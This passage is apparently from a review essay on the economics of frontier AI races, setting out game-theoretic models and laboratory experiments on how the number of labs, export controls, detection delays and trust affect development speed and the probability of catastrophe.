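If the loss is as large as the prize, the critical size is nine firms when d is 10 per cent, three when it is 25 per cent, and one when it is 50 per cent. In the full model, d varies with how the firms divide their budgets. Still, people who disagree about the danger of AI will also disagree about whether three leading companies are already too many.

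Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. It also makes catastrophe less likely below the critical size and more likely above it. A simplified model of the race, in which the danger depends on the share of its budget that a firm spends on safety, shows how this can happen. Firms that expect to gain from AGI hurry both to beat their rivals and to get the benefits sooner. Larger budgets bring AGI close in any case, so these firms gain less from hurrying it further and can spend a larger share on safety. Firms that expect to lose from AGI still want to beat their rivals, but they hold back a little because they would like AGI to come later. Larger budgets weaken that restraint, since AGI will soon arrive whatever one firm does.

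Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the best policy may combine limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain, so that they can work on safety as well as new capabilities. Successful export controls would approximate this combination if the remaining firms were below the critical size. The researchers also found that a firm can gain from credibly promising to go slowly, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too.

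### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of adding another frontier developer, or "lab", to the race. Gan models a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends a fixed 5 per cent of its compute on safety research, chooses what share to spend on making models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

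The danger is a loss of control over AI or another catastrophic failure, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. More capable models and faster progress both increase the danger, while safety research builds knowledge that reduces it at every later stage. Going slowly gives this knowledge more time to grow, but it also exposes the labs to already dangerous models for longer. With Gan's numbers, the added knowledge reduces the risk more than the longer exposure increases it.

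He measures danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates at which a catastrophe might strike. A cumulative hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e⁻ᴴ (here e is the mathematical constant 2.718), so a probability of 75 per cent corresponds to a hazard of 1.39. In equilibrium, a lab accepts one more month of delay when a month's delay by the whole industry would reduce the cumulative hazard by at least

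N × r + k × (N − 1) × P ÷ (P + N × B)

The symbols have these meanings and values:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 per cent.
- k measures how much the contest rewards an early arrival. At 7.5 per cent a month, a lab that arrives a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning.
- P is the commercial prize that only the winner gets.
- B is what every lab is worth at the end without the prize, if no catastrophe has happened. Gan sets P at three times B.

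The formula comes from the incentives of a lab that speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier. The lab gets its reward a month sooner, which is worth r, and takes some of its rivals' chances of the prize, which is worth k × (N − 1) × P ÷ (P + N × B), divided by N. Its own research accounts for only 1/N of the industry's hazard, so the lab counts only that fraction of the hazard a month would save. Multiplying both sides by N gives the formula.

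The more labs there are, the more a month's delay must improve safety before any of them will wait. For two labs, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 7.5 × 1 × 3/5 = 4.5, for a total of 5.0 per cent a month. The total is 0.75 + 7.5 × 2 × 3/6 = 8.25 per cent for three labs and 1.0 + 7.5 × 3 × 3/7, or about 10.6 per cent, for four.

| | Hazard saving a lab demands for a month's delay | Share of compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
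|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A saving of 8.3 per cent would lower a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe to about 73 per cent. The last row shows the research share that would earn the labs the most in total if every lab had to use the same one. Under such a rule, no lab can gain on another and the industry takes all the hazard into account, so only the discount rate is left in the formula.

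In this model, going from three labs to two lowers the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while binding three labs to a common rule lowers it by 69 points.

The figures come from an illustrative calibration and are not forecasts. The three labs, the 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that three labs would spend half their compute on capability research and chose k to produce that result. The model therefore predicts only how the figures change when the number of labs or the rule changes, not the figures for three labs. If the starting probability were 25 per cent instead of 75, three racing labs would accept a month's delay for a saving of 1.7 per cent, and a common rule would lower the probability to about 4 per cent. If the starting probability is below about 12 per cent, or the takeoff period is shorter than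 about 13 months, no value of k leads three labs to spend half their compute on capability research. The model also has each lab choose one research share and keep it throughout. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change speed or pause at any time.

The table also assumes that, at any given research share, the industry's total hazard is the same however many labs there are. This isolates the effect of competition, but it is an odd way to model export controls, since a developer that leaves the frontier presumably stops adding its own risk of accidents. Gan also solved the model with a fixed hazard for each lab. By his formula for that case, labs demand 7.5 per cent a month when there are two, 8.3 when there are three, 8.0 when there are four, and 7.5 when there are five, so each lab races hardest when there are three. Total risk still rises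 with every lab added, at least up to the five Gan tried, because each brings its own hazard.

### One careful lab, and labs that publish everything

If one of three labs cuts its research to the common-rule share of 0.06 per cent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction when the same limit binds all three. With a milder limit, one lab acting alone achieves a slightly larger fraction of the full reduction. If one lab limits its research to 10 per cent, the probability falls to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if a rule holds all three to that limit.

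When one lab slows down slightly, how its rivals respond depends on the number of labs. In Gan's model with N labs, the rivals also slow down if P ÷ B is greater than N × (N − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. With two labs the threshold is zero, so when one slows down, the other always does too. For the others to slow down, the prize must be more than three times B with three labs, and more than eight times B with four. This partly supports the few-actors argument's claim that a few companies can slow down without a law, but the support is strong only for two companies.

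Safety requirements that do not limit speed reduce risk less than one might expect. If all three labs raise their safety spending from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, they also raise capability research to 75 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, will not slow the race.

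Full publication removes the race. If every lab immediately publishes its capability findings, all of them work from the same frontier, so no lab can get ahead and speed no longer improves anyone's odds of winning the prize. Each lab's research also moves the whole industry forward, so a lab that weighs the benefits of its own speed must weigh the hazard in the same proportion. The labs therefore slow to the pace of the common rule without a government to enforce it.

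Real publication would be slower and less complete than this. A lab that publishes a few months late has a head start for those months, and a lab that keeps some findings private again has a reason to hurry. Published findings would also reach foreign developers, whom Gan leaves out of the model. Export controls might reduce this problem, because a rival that knows the methods still needs the chips.

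### Fewer racers with more chips each

If export controls push Chinese developers off the frontier while chips are scarce, the race has fewer entrants and each remaining one has more compute. In most of these models, having fewer entrants lowers the risk. The extra compute can lower it further or raise it.

Extra chips play almost no role in Gan's model. Research speed depends on a lab's total compute multiplied by the share it spends on research, so a lab with twice as many chips can keep the same speed with half the share. The formula for delay gives it no reason to go faster, so it uses the spare chips to serve customers. Only labs that already put everything they can into research would speed up. With twice the compute, four such labs could finish the takeoff period in as little as 11.5 months, compared with 14.6. But Gan's labs earn nothing from customers during this period, so his model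 is a poor test of how companies would use extra chips.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled the purchase of compute directly. Their developers buy it at a given price and divide it between performance and safety. When supply is limited, a ban on sales to China should make chips cheaper for American buyers, much as a price cut does in the model. Three numbers determine the result. Performance grows as compute to the power β, safety grows as compute to the power α, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. If a developer multiplies its compute by a factor c and divides it as before, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by

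c to the power (α − θ × β)

When α and β are both 0.5, the exponent is positive if θ is below 1, and cheaper compute then makes identical developers safer. If θ is above 1, cheaper compute makes them more dangerous.

The same formula can compare the effect of having fewer developers with the effect of each having more compute. If four developers each have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster, the chance that all four avoid one is 66 per cent. With one developer gone, the chance for the other three is 73 per cent. If the three also receive its chips, each has a third more compute. With a θ of 1.5, each developer's odds of safety then fall by 7 per cent and the joint chance falls to 71 per cent, so most of the gain from having one developer fewer remains. θ would have to be above 3 to cancel the gain entirely. This calculation assumes that developers divide their compute as before, and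 nobody has measured θ for frontier AI.

The risk also depends on who gets the chips. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. But a small subsidy can make disaster more likely. Export controls give several close American competitors more chips at once, which is much closer to a general price cut than to a large subsidy for one developer.

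Controls could also enlarge the prize by keeping Chinese companies out of foreign markets. In Gan's formula, going from four labs to three lowers the saving that each lab demands from 10.6 to 8.3 per cent a month. If the prize also grew from three times B to about 5.8 times B, the three labs would race as hard as the four did. The effect of going from three labs to two is more robust, because at these values no prize would make two labs race as hard as three.

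All of these calculations assume that the excluded developer leaves the race. If export controls only delay the Chinese developers by a year or so, American companies gain the extra compute while the number of racers may stay the same, depending on whether the delayed developers can still win. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams are fully informed, a developer in third place does not affect the leader's safety until it threatens to take second place, however many chips it has.

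## Models of close rivals: when they speed up and when they stop

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a fully informed winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. Other economists have fixed the number of competitors, usually at two, and varied the gap between them. Some of their models show when close rivals speed up, which is the core of the tempo objection. Others show when rivals would stop, and what each must know about the other before stopping.

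### Effort and distance

The main model in *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) resembles a tug-of-war. Two firms do research with uncertain results, and only the gap between them matters. The leader puts in more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap closes. When the firms are level, the next success decides which becomes the favourite. If one is far ahead, a single success hardly changes the odds, so neither gains much from trying harder. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found the same pattern in a two-stage race, where the leader does more research than the follower and both do more if the follower catches up. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) also found the most effort among tied players in the laboratory, but its results gave the theory only limited support.

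*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race in which firms compete vigorously when they are nearly even, and the others drop out once one pulls far enough ahead. A follower can still come back if the research has several separate stages, or if the leader sees its rivals' progress only after a delay. AI development has both features, since new methods open new stages and companies keep their latest models private for a time. Followers in AI therefore have less reason to drop out than followers in a simple patent race.

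### Escaping a level rival

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) applied this idea to a whole economy. In the model, each industry has two firms, and each innovation cuts a firm's costs by one step. A laggard must draw level with the leader before it can compete for the lead.

A firm's incentive to innovate is the difference between its profit after an innovation and its profit before. Fiercer competition greatly lowers the profits of two evenly matched firms, because neither can charge more than the other. It lowers a leader's profit by less, and sometimes raises it. Evenly matched firms therefore gain more from getting ahead, even though the industry as a whole earns less.

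The next table applies the model's profit formulas to steps that cut costs by about 12 per cent. Competition depends on α, which measures how readily customers switch between the two products. Profits are percentages of industry revenue, and gains are in percentage points.

| α | Profit of a level firm | Level firm's gain from moving one step ahead | Laggard's gain from catching up one step |
|---|---|---|---|
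| 0 (customers never switch) | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 1 (identical products) | 0% | 11.9 | 0 |

As competition intensifies, the gain from advancing keeps growing for a firm level with its rival, but for a laggard it grows and then disappears. This is because catching up with a fierce competitor brings no immediate profit, which leaves the laggard only the distant prospect of taking the lead.

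These opposite effects can produce an inverted U, in which innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls. Suppose a lead can never exceed one step, each level firm innovates at a rate of a per year, and a laggard catches up at a rate of b per year. The frontier advances only when one of two level firms innovates, after which the other must catch up. The average time between advances is therefore

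1 ÷ (2 × a) + 1 ÷ b

With mild competition, at a = 0.25 and b = 1, an advance takes three years. Stiffer competition might raise a to 0.5 and lower b to 0.8, which shortens the wait to 2.25 years. With fierce competition, at a = 1 and b = 0.25, level firms separate within months, but the laggard takes years to catch up, so the wait grows to 4.5 years. These rates are illustrative. In the full model, Aghion and colleagues found that growth usually keeps rising as competition increases, and that the inverted U appears only for some parameter values.

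Frontier AI is probably on the rising part of the curve. AI developers overtake one another without first drawing level, so a laggard has better prospects than the model allows. The number of firms in the model is fixed, so more competition means more similar products. Three American companies selling AI models that customers can easily swap would count as fierce competitors, whether or not Chinese companies trailed them.

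Aghion and colleagues found that a little imitation almost always speeds growth, because it puts more firms level with each other, while a lot of imitation stops growth by removing the reward for innovating. Distillation is a form of imitation. If Chinese developers draw level by copying, shutting them out removes a rival the leader would otherwise have to escape. But if they remain months behind despite copying, the leader is mainly trying to escape the other American companies.

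### What rivals know about each other

None of these models includes a danger of disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the team with the highest score always wins. In the new version two states compete, and luck also plays a part. If one state's performance exceeds the other's by g, it wins with probability

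1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × g))

where exp(x) is 2.718 to the power x, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A performance advantage of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6, and 88 per cent when m is 20. Performance is again capability minus safety, and e is enmity.

Consider two states that know they are exactly level. A state that gives up a small amount of safety ε now raises its chance of winning by m × ε ÷ 4. Balancing this gain against the added risk of disaster, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, gives

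s = 2 ÷ (m × e), up to a maximum of 1

Doubling the decisiveness therefore halves the safety level, once the race is decisive enough for anyone to take less than full precautions. The next table gives the model's solutions for e = 0.9. A capability gap of 1 is large enough for the leader to take full precautions and still match a rival that takes none.

| Capability gap | Chance of disaster, m = 4 | Chance of disaster, m = 10 |
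|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 53% |
| 1 | 10% | 9% |

Learning the size of the gap can raise or lower the risk, because states cut more corners when they discover they are close and fewer when they discover they are far apart. Which effect is larger on average depends on decisiveness (m). In the main example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above.

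Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the Cold War. The Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957, showing that it was slightly ahead, and the United States rushed to launch its own within four months. In the missile race, Soviet leaders boasted without proof, and the US Air Force believed that it was far behind. By 1961, the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had only four long-range missiles to its own 40. The researchers chose these cases to fit the model, so the cases show how its mechanisms might work but do not test it.

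Whether AI companies become more reckless when they know they are close depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small advantage improves the odds of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as with larger models built by known methods. When progress depends on finding a new method, luck matters more and the race is less decisive. The race is also more dangerous if the loser's system can also cause a disaster, because each side then bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness.

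A wider gap between rivals is not always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can either wait for better safety knowledge or deploy a risky technology at once. If the rivals are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard deploys a dangerous version, and the risk to both states falls if it catches up. A weak or only moderately hostile laggard waits instead. Export controls aim to make China a laggard, and they may also add to its hostility. On this account, the controls are safest if they leave Chinese developers too far behind to take that risk, and most dangerous if they hold those developers back only slightly.

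Similar technology can also speed up a release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, modelled two firms that each choose whether to release an AI product now or test it first. Early release wins a larger share of the market. If the products are similar, a firm with a safe product can expect its rival's to be safe too. It therefore expects to face a competitor later, which makes an early start more valuable. But a firm can also learn from a rival's release whether similar technology is safe. When tests are unreliable, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk, and both may release later than would maximize their joint profit. Frontier developers use similar methods, so they have both the incentive to release early and the incentive to wait.

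### How far two firms go before they stop

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask why firms that would all like to stop might keep going.

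In the model, two firms advance their technology at the same steady speed until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm that stops keeps earning profits from its existing technology, but those profits shrink if its rival continues. The hazard, or the rate at which a disaster might occur, depends on the most advanced technology and falls to zero once both firms have stopped. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

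A firm alone in the race compares the hazard with the percentage by which a little more technology would raise its profit. It stops when the hazard becomes the larger of the two. This comparison gives two limits on how far the frontier advances if each firm immediately sees the other stop:

- The floor is where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never got started.
- The ceiling is where a firm would stop if it treated its rival's technology as frozen at its present level, so that any further progress would put it ahead.

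The ceiling holds because each firm can stop there knowing that the other will follow at once. After one firm stops, the other faces a rival that is actually frozen, and the ceiling is by definition the point at which a firm in that position no longer wants to continue.

In one example, a firm that is one unit of technology ahead takes 73 per cent of the market, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises by about half with each unit. With a moderate set of values from the paper, the floor is at 1.9 units and the ceiling at 3.5. The chance of a disaster before the floor is 44 per cent, and before the ceiling it is 78 per cent. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh calculate for such values, both firms go to the ceiling. A monopolist would stop at 1.0 unit, with a 22 per cent chance of disaster.

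Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for the ceiling extends to more than two firms. A firm that stops knows the others will see this and stop in turn, down to the last firm, which also prefers to stop. The ceiling rises with the number of firms, because a firm with a smaller share of the market has more to take from the others. In the example, n evenly matched firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.3 + (1 − 1 ÷ n). The chance of disaster by then is 78 per cent for two firms, 85 per cent for three and 90 per cent for six. Having a close rival at all matters much more here than having three fewer of them.

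### When a firm cannot see its rival stop

An AI company can announce a pause and continue in private, so rivals may take months to be sure it has stopped. In the second version of the model, a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay of random length. During this delay, the firm that stopped first keeps losing customers to its rival, and the danger of disaster continues.

If firms take long enough to detect that a rival has stopped, endless racing is an equilibrium, because neither firm gains by stopping while the other continues. In one example, a constant hazard would bring disaster after a year on average. A firm values mutual stopping at ten years of its current profit, racing forever at 1.2 years, and stopping while its rival never notices at 0.7 years. Because mutual stopping is worth so much more than the alternatives, a firm will stop first even if there is only a small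 chance that its rival will notice and stop too before disaster strikes. Endless racing is an equilibrium in this example only when detection takes more than 15 years on average, and even then it is not the only equilibrium.

Faster detection also tempts each firm to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped, so both may continue past the ceiling while they wait. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under some conditions on profits and hazard, this wait is short when detection is fast. When the detection delay is already short, halving it roughly halves the upper bound on how far the frontier is expected to pass the ceiling.

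### How much trust stopping requires

These results assume that each firm knows the other would stop if it saw a good reason to. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may be of a kind that never stops, whatever happens. A firm's trust is the probability it gives to its rival being rational. The equilibria fall into three regions:

- At low trust, no firm ever stops and disaster is certain.
- At intermediate trust, rational firms may stop together, but they may also race forever.
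- At high trust, rational firms can still stop together, and the chance that two of them race forever is limited and falls quickly as trust grows.

The table gives the boundaries in the example above for three average detection delays.

| Average delay | Disaster is certain below | High trust begins above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 15 months | 11% | 13% |
| 6 months | 8% | 8% |

A modest improvement in monitoring might be worse than none, while a large one would help. With a two-year detection delay, firms that trust each other at 10 per cent can stop together. If the delay shortens to 15 months, each firm loses less by waiting for proof, so it prefers to keep racing until it has seen the other stop, and ruin becomes certain. At six months, a rival responds to a first stop so quickly that stopping first is worthwhile, and the same firms are in the high-trust region.

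Firms need little trust here because the danger is extreme. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, firms with a two-year delay would need 38 per cent trust to avoid certain ruin. Firms that were less afraid would need even more trust, or a common rule that made trust unnecessary.

Even high trust does not protect rational firms from a rival that really never stops. If each firm has a 90 per cent chance of being rational, the chance that all are rational is 81 per cent with two firms, 73 per cent with three and 53 per cent with six. This decline is a stronger reason to want few developers than the height of the ceiling, and it applies to any developer that can advance the frontier by itself.

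### Keeping a promise month after month

A real AI company can resume work after a pause, so an agreement must give it a reason to keep complying. Economists usually study this problem with firms that could all profit from a high price but are each tempted to undercut the others. In tacit collusion, firms keep to a common policy without an explicit agreement because each expects the others to retaliate if it deviates. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the standard condition for such collusion to last.

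Suppose N equal firms share a profit of 1 in each period. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar of profit next period. A firm that cooperates earns 1 ÷ N in every period, which is worth 1 ÷ (N × (1 − δ)) in total. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, and a price war then leaves it with nothing. Cooperation pays if

δ ≥ 1 − 1 ÷ N

The threshold is 0.50 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.83 for six. More firms make cheating more attractive because each has a smaller share to lose and a larger one to take. If the others need T periods to react, a cheat keeps the whole profit for T periods, and the condition becomes

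δ ≥ (1 − 1 ÷ N) to the power 1 ÷ T

With periods of one month, the minimum discount factors are as follows.

| Firms | Reaction after 1 month | After 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

A company that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year has a monthly discount factor of about 0.99, which is high enough for cooperation in every case in the table. Ordinary impatience would therefore not prevent six AI companies from cooperating, even with a year's delay.

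Innovation is a greater obstacle, as Ivaldi and colleagues point out. Future cooperation is worth less if a breakthrough might drive the existing firms out of the market. A 5 per cent monthly chance of this lowers the effective discount factor from 0.99 to 0.94. Two firms can then tolerate a delay of nearly 12 months, three firms almost 7 months, and six firms about 3. These figures are too high for AI, because a company that secretly speeds up also raises its own chance of making the breakthrough. If it succeeds, the others may have no way to retaliate.

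Evenly matched firms race hardest, but they also find it easiest to cooperate. With two firms, cooperation can last only if the discount factor is at least one minus the smaller firm's share of the profit, so a firm with 20 per cent of the profit needs a discount factor of at least 0.8. A firm with much lower costs than its rivals is also hard to hold to an agreement, because it has little to fear from a price war. The AI equivalent might be a company with far more compute than the others, which would expect to win if an agreement broke down.

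New entrants weaken cooperation because they take away future profits whether or not the existing firms keep to their agreement. If an outsider takes away the profits in half of all periods, the threshold for cooperation between two firms rises from 0.50 to 0.67, the same as for three firms with no outsider. Export controls could therefore help American companies keep an agreement by making entry harder, even if the number of companies in the agreement did not change.

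Cooperation may not happen even when the condition is met. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that theory identifies which outcomes firms could sustain, not which one they will settle on. Firms that set prices at least know what a high price is, but AI companies would have to agree on what counts as going slowly, and each would have to be able to recognise a breach.

### Three level companies in place of a wider field

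The effect of export controls on the race depends on where the excluded developers stood in it. The next table applies Emery-Xu and colleagues' model to more than two developers that know one another's capabilities, with m = 4 and e = 0.9. The gaps are on the same scale as before.

| Developers in the race | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Six level | 67% |
| Three level, and three behind by 0.5 | 63% |
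| Three level, and three behind by 1 | 59% |
| Three level | 58% |
| One leader, and five behind by 0.5 | 61% |
| One leader, and five behind by 1 | 38% |
| One leader, and two behind by 1 | 20% |

Removing three developers that were level with the leaders lowers the risk of disaster by 9 percentage points, while removing three that were already far behind barely changes it. A field of six with one clear leader is safer than three level companies if the lead is large, but not if it is half as large. The difference is greater in a more decisive race (m = 10), where the chance of disaster is 83 per cent for three level companies and 26 per cent for a leader with five rivals a full unit behind.

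This supports only part of the tempo objection. Three level companies race harder than a wide field with a clear leader, but if the top three were already level, export controls would not have made them so. In this model, controls would increase the risk only if they brought the leading companies closer together, for instance by giving the second and third more of the scarce chips than the first. The table also uses the same enmity for every developer and leaves out the larger prize and extra chips that the survivors might receive.

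The case for having few developers at the frontier is stronger when the goal is to get them to stop. With three equally advanced developers instead of six, an agreement to stop can survive a detection delay of almost seven months instead of three, and there are fewer companies that might never stop. A clear leader could slow down alone, but three equally advanced companies would each need to see the others slow down.

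Their slowdown would also have a time limit, because excluded developers would keep advancing. Once one of them came close, it would have to join the agreement or the leaders would have reason to leave it. If the leaders had a 12-month lead and halved their speed while the followers kept their usual pace, the followers would catch up in about two years.

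## Laboratory experiments on racing and on tacit agreement

In the models in the last two sections, competitors are assumed to work out their best choices and expect their rivals to do the same. Experimenters can check whether people behave this way by paying volunteers to compete in a simplified race or market. Such experiments can help assess two claims of the few-actors argument, that fewer developers agree more easily and that a lead leaves room to slow down. They can also test the tempo objection. They can't test the argument's other two claims, that chip controls keep developers off the frontier and that US law reaches those that remain.

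### A race between safe and unsafe development

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, of whom 340 finished. Each player ran a company in a race against one other company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied companies split the prize.

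Unsafe development could backfire, but only on a player who won or tied. Such a player might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, with probability

maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The next table shows the points a player can expect in a nine-round race under these rules.

| How the race goes | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
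|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One player chooses Unsafe once, the rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |

The last row is for the player who chose Unsafe. A single Unsafe round is enough to win, and even in the 90 per cent group the setback risk from it is only 10 per cent. The incentive to be the first to choose Unsafe was therefore nearly the same in all three groups, although an all-out race was far riskier in some than in others.

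Before collecting data, the researchers publicly registered a prediction that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. The two groups behaved almost identically. Players' appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, did not predict who chose Unsafe. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing the first results, and its members chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation.

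The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers chose the comparisons after seeing the data. The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. When the analysis adjusted for differences between pairs in their usual level of Unsafe play, the figure fell to 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Neither number cleanly measures imitation, because a pair's usual level may itself result from the players copying each other early on.

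The evidence on falling behind is weaker. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds of choosing it again rose by about a fifth with each step of lead. Across all situations, position had no clear effect. Choosing Unsafe also put players ahead, so the data cannot fully separate the effect of leading from the habits of players who tend to lead.

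The experiment modestly supports the idea that haste by one company provokes haste by another, but offers very little support for the idea that a leader uses its lead to be careful. Every race had two players, so the results cannot show whether three companies race harder than six.

### Language models in the same race

A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to language models (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). People had chosen Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in the first five rounds. Among the seven models the researchers compared with people, the rate ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

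Models whose averages were similar to people's still played differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54 per cent of the time, but its choices depended little on its rival's. In a statistical model built to predict each choice, the rival's previous move carried 7 per cent of the weight for GPT-5.4-nano and 48 per cent for people. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. People had not shown this sensitivity to risk. People also differed more from one another. When the researchers sorted the races into eleven typical patterns of play, people's races fell into all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

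The researchers also ran races with three, four and five companies, using two small OpenAI models. The table shows the share of Unsafe choices and what each company earned per round, before the final prize, if all companies made the same choice.

| Companies | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano | Points per round, all Safe | Points per round, all Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% | 0.33 | 1.33 |
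| 4 | 27% | 87% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 22% | 84% | −0.20 | 0.80 |

Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of companies in either model. The payoffs also changed with group size, so that with five companies, a round in which all of them played safe lost money. Pham and colleagues therefore do not attribute the differences to the number of companies. They ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and had no matching two-player races for comparison.

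The wording of the prompt affected the models' choices far more than the number of companies did. Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When the researchers gave a detailed comprehension test to another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. These results provide little evidence about how the number of rivals would affect human decision-makers.

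### Investment by level rivals and by laggards

The step-by-step theory of innovation predicts that fiercer competition makes firms with equal technology invest more and may make laggards invest less. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) tested this in Zurich, mostly with students. In the main experiment, 86 people played in pairs. In each period, one of the two could buy a chance of moving up one step in technology. The price rose steeply, from 6 points for a 10 per cent chance to 24 for 20 per cent and 96 for 40 per cent. A laggard got an extra 30 percentage points free, to represent copying.

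A player who was ahead earned 200 points per period, and one who was behind earned nothing. Players who were level split the 200 points when there was no competition and earned nothing under full competition. Each player decided how much to invest if level and how much if behind, and a computer then picked the starting position at random. The random choice matters because in real industries the firms that fall behind may differ from the others in many ways.

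The table shows the average chance of success that players bought in the first period, calculated from the reported differences. Long games had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each period, and short games had an 80 per cent chance.

| Position and length of game | No competition | Full competition |
|---|---|---|
| Level, long game | 28% | 38% |
| Level, short game | 21% | 27% |
| Laggard, long game | 30% | 24% |
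| Laggard, short game | 26% | 15% |

The theory's main predictions held. Competition made level players try harder and laggards give up sooner, and it discouraged laggards most when the game was likely to end soon. But players spent more than the potential earnings justified. In a short game with full competition, a laggard who caught up earned nothing that period, and the game then had an 80 per cent chance of ending. Laggards still spent about 14 points on a 15 per cent chance of catching up. Some people evidently dislike being behind even when catching up does not pay, and the profit calculations in the formal models leave this out.

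In a second experiment, 118 people played for 50 periods. The leading player in a pair finished at step 11.7 on average with no competition and at step 13.5 with full competition. That is about 15 per cent more progress, even though pairs in full competition were tied for less of the time.

These results support the core of the tempo objection, that level rivals speed up when being level earns them little. They do not show what effect having fewer rivals would have, because every market had two players. By this mechanism, removing Chinese models would lead the American companies to slow down if it let them charge more while they were level. The main experiment also did not test how a leader uses its lead, since only level players and laggards could invest.

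An earlier experiment did vary the number of contestants. According to Aghion and colleagues, Isaac and Reynolds ran one-period patent races in 1988 and found that adding contestants reduced each one's investment but raised the total. This matches Loury's model, in which firms pay up front, and supports the argument that fewer actors would make the race slower.

### How many sellers can hold back in silence

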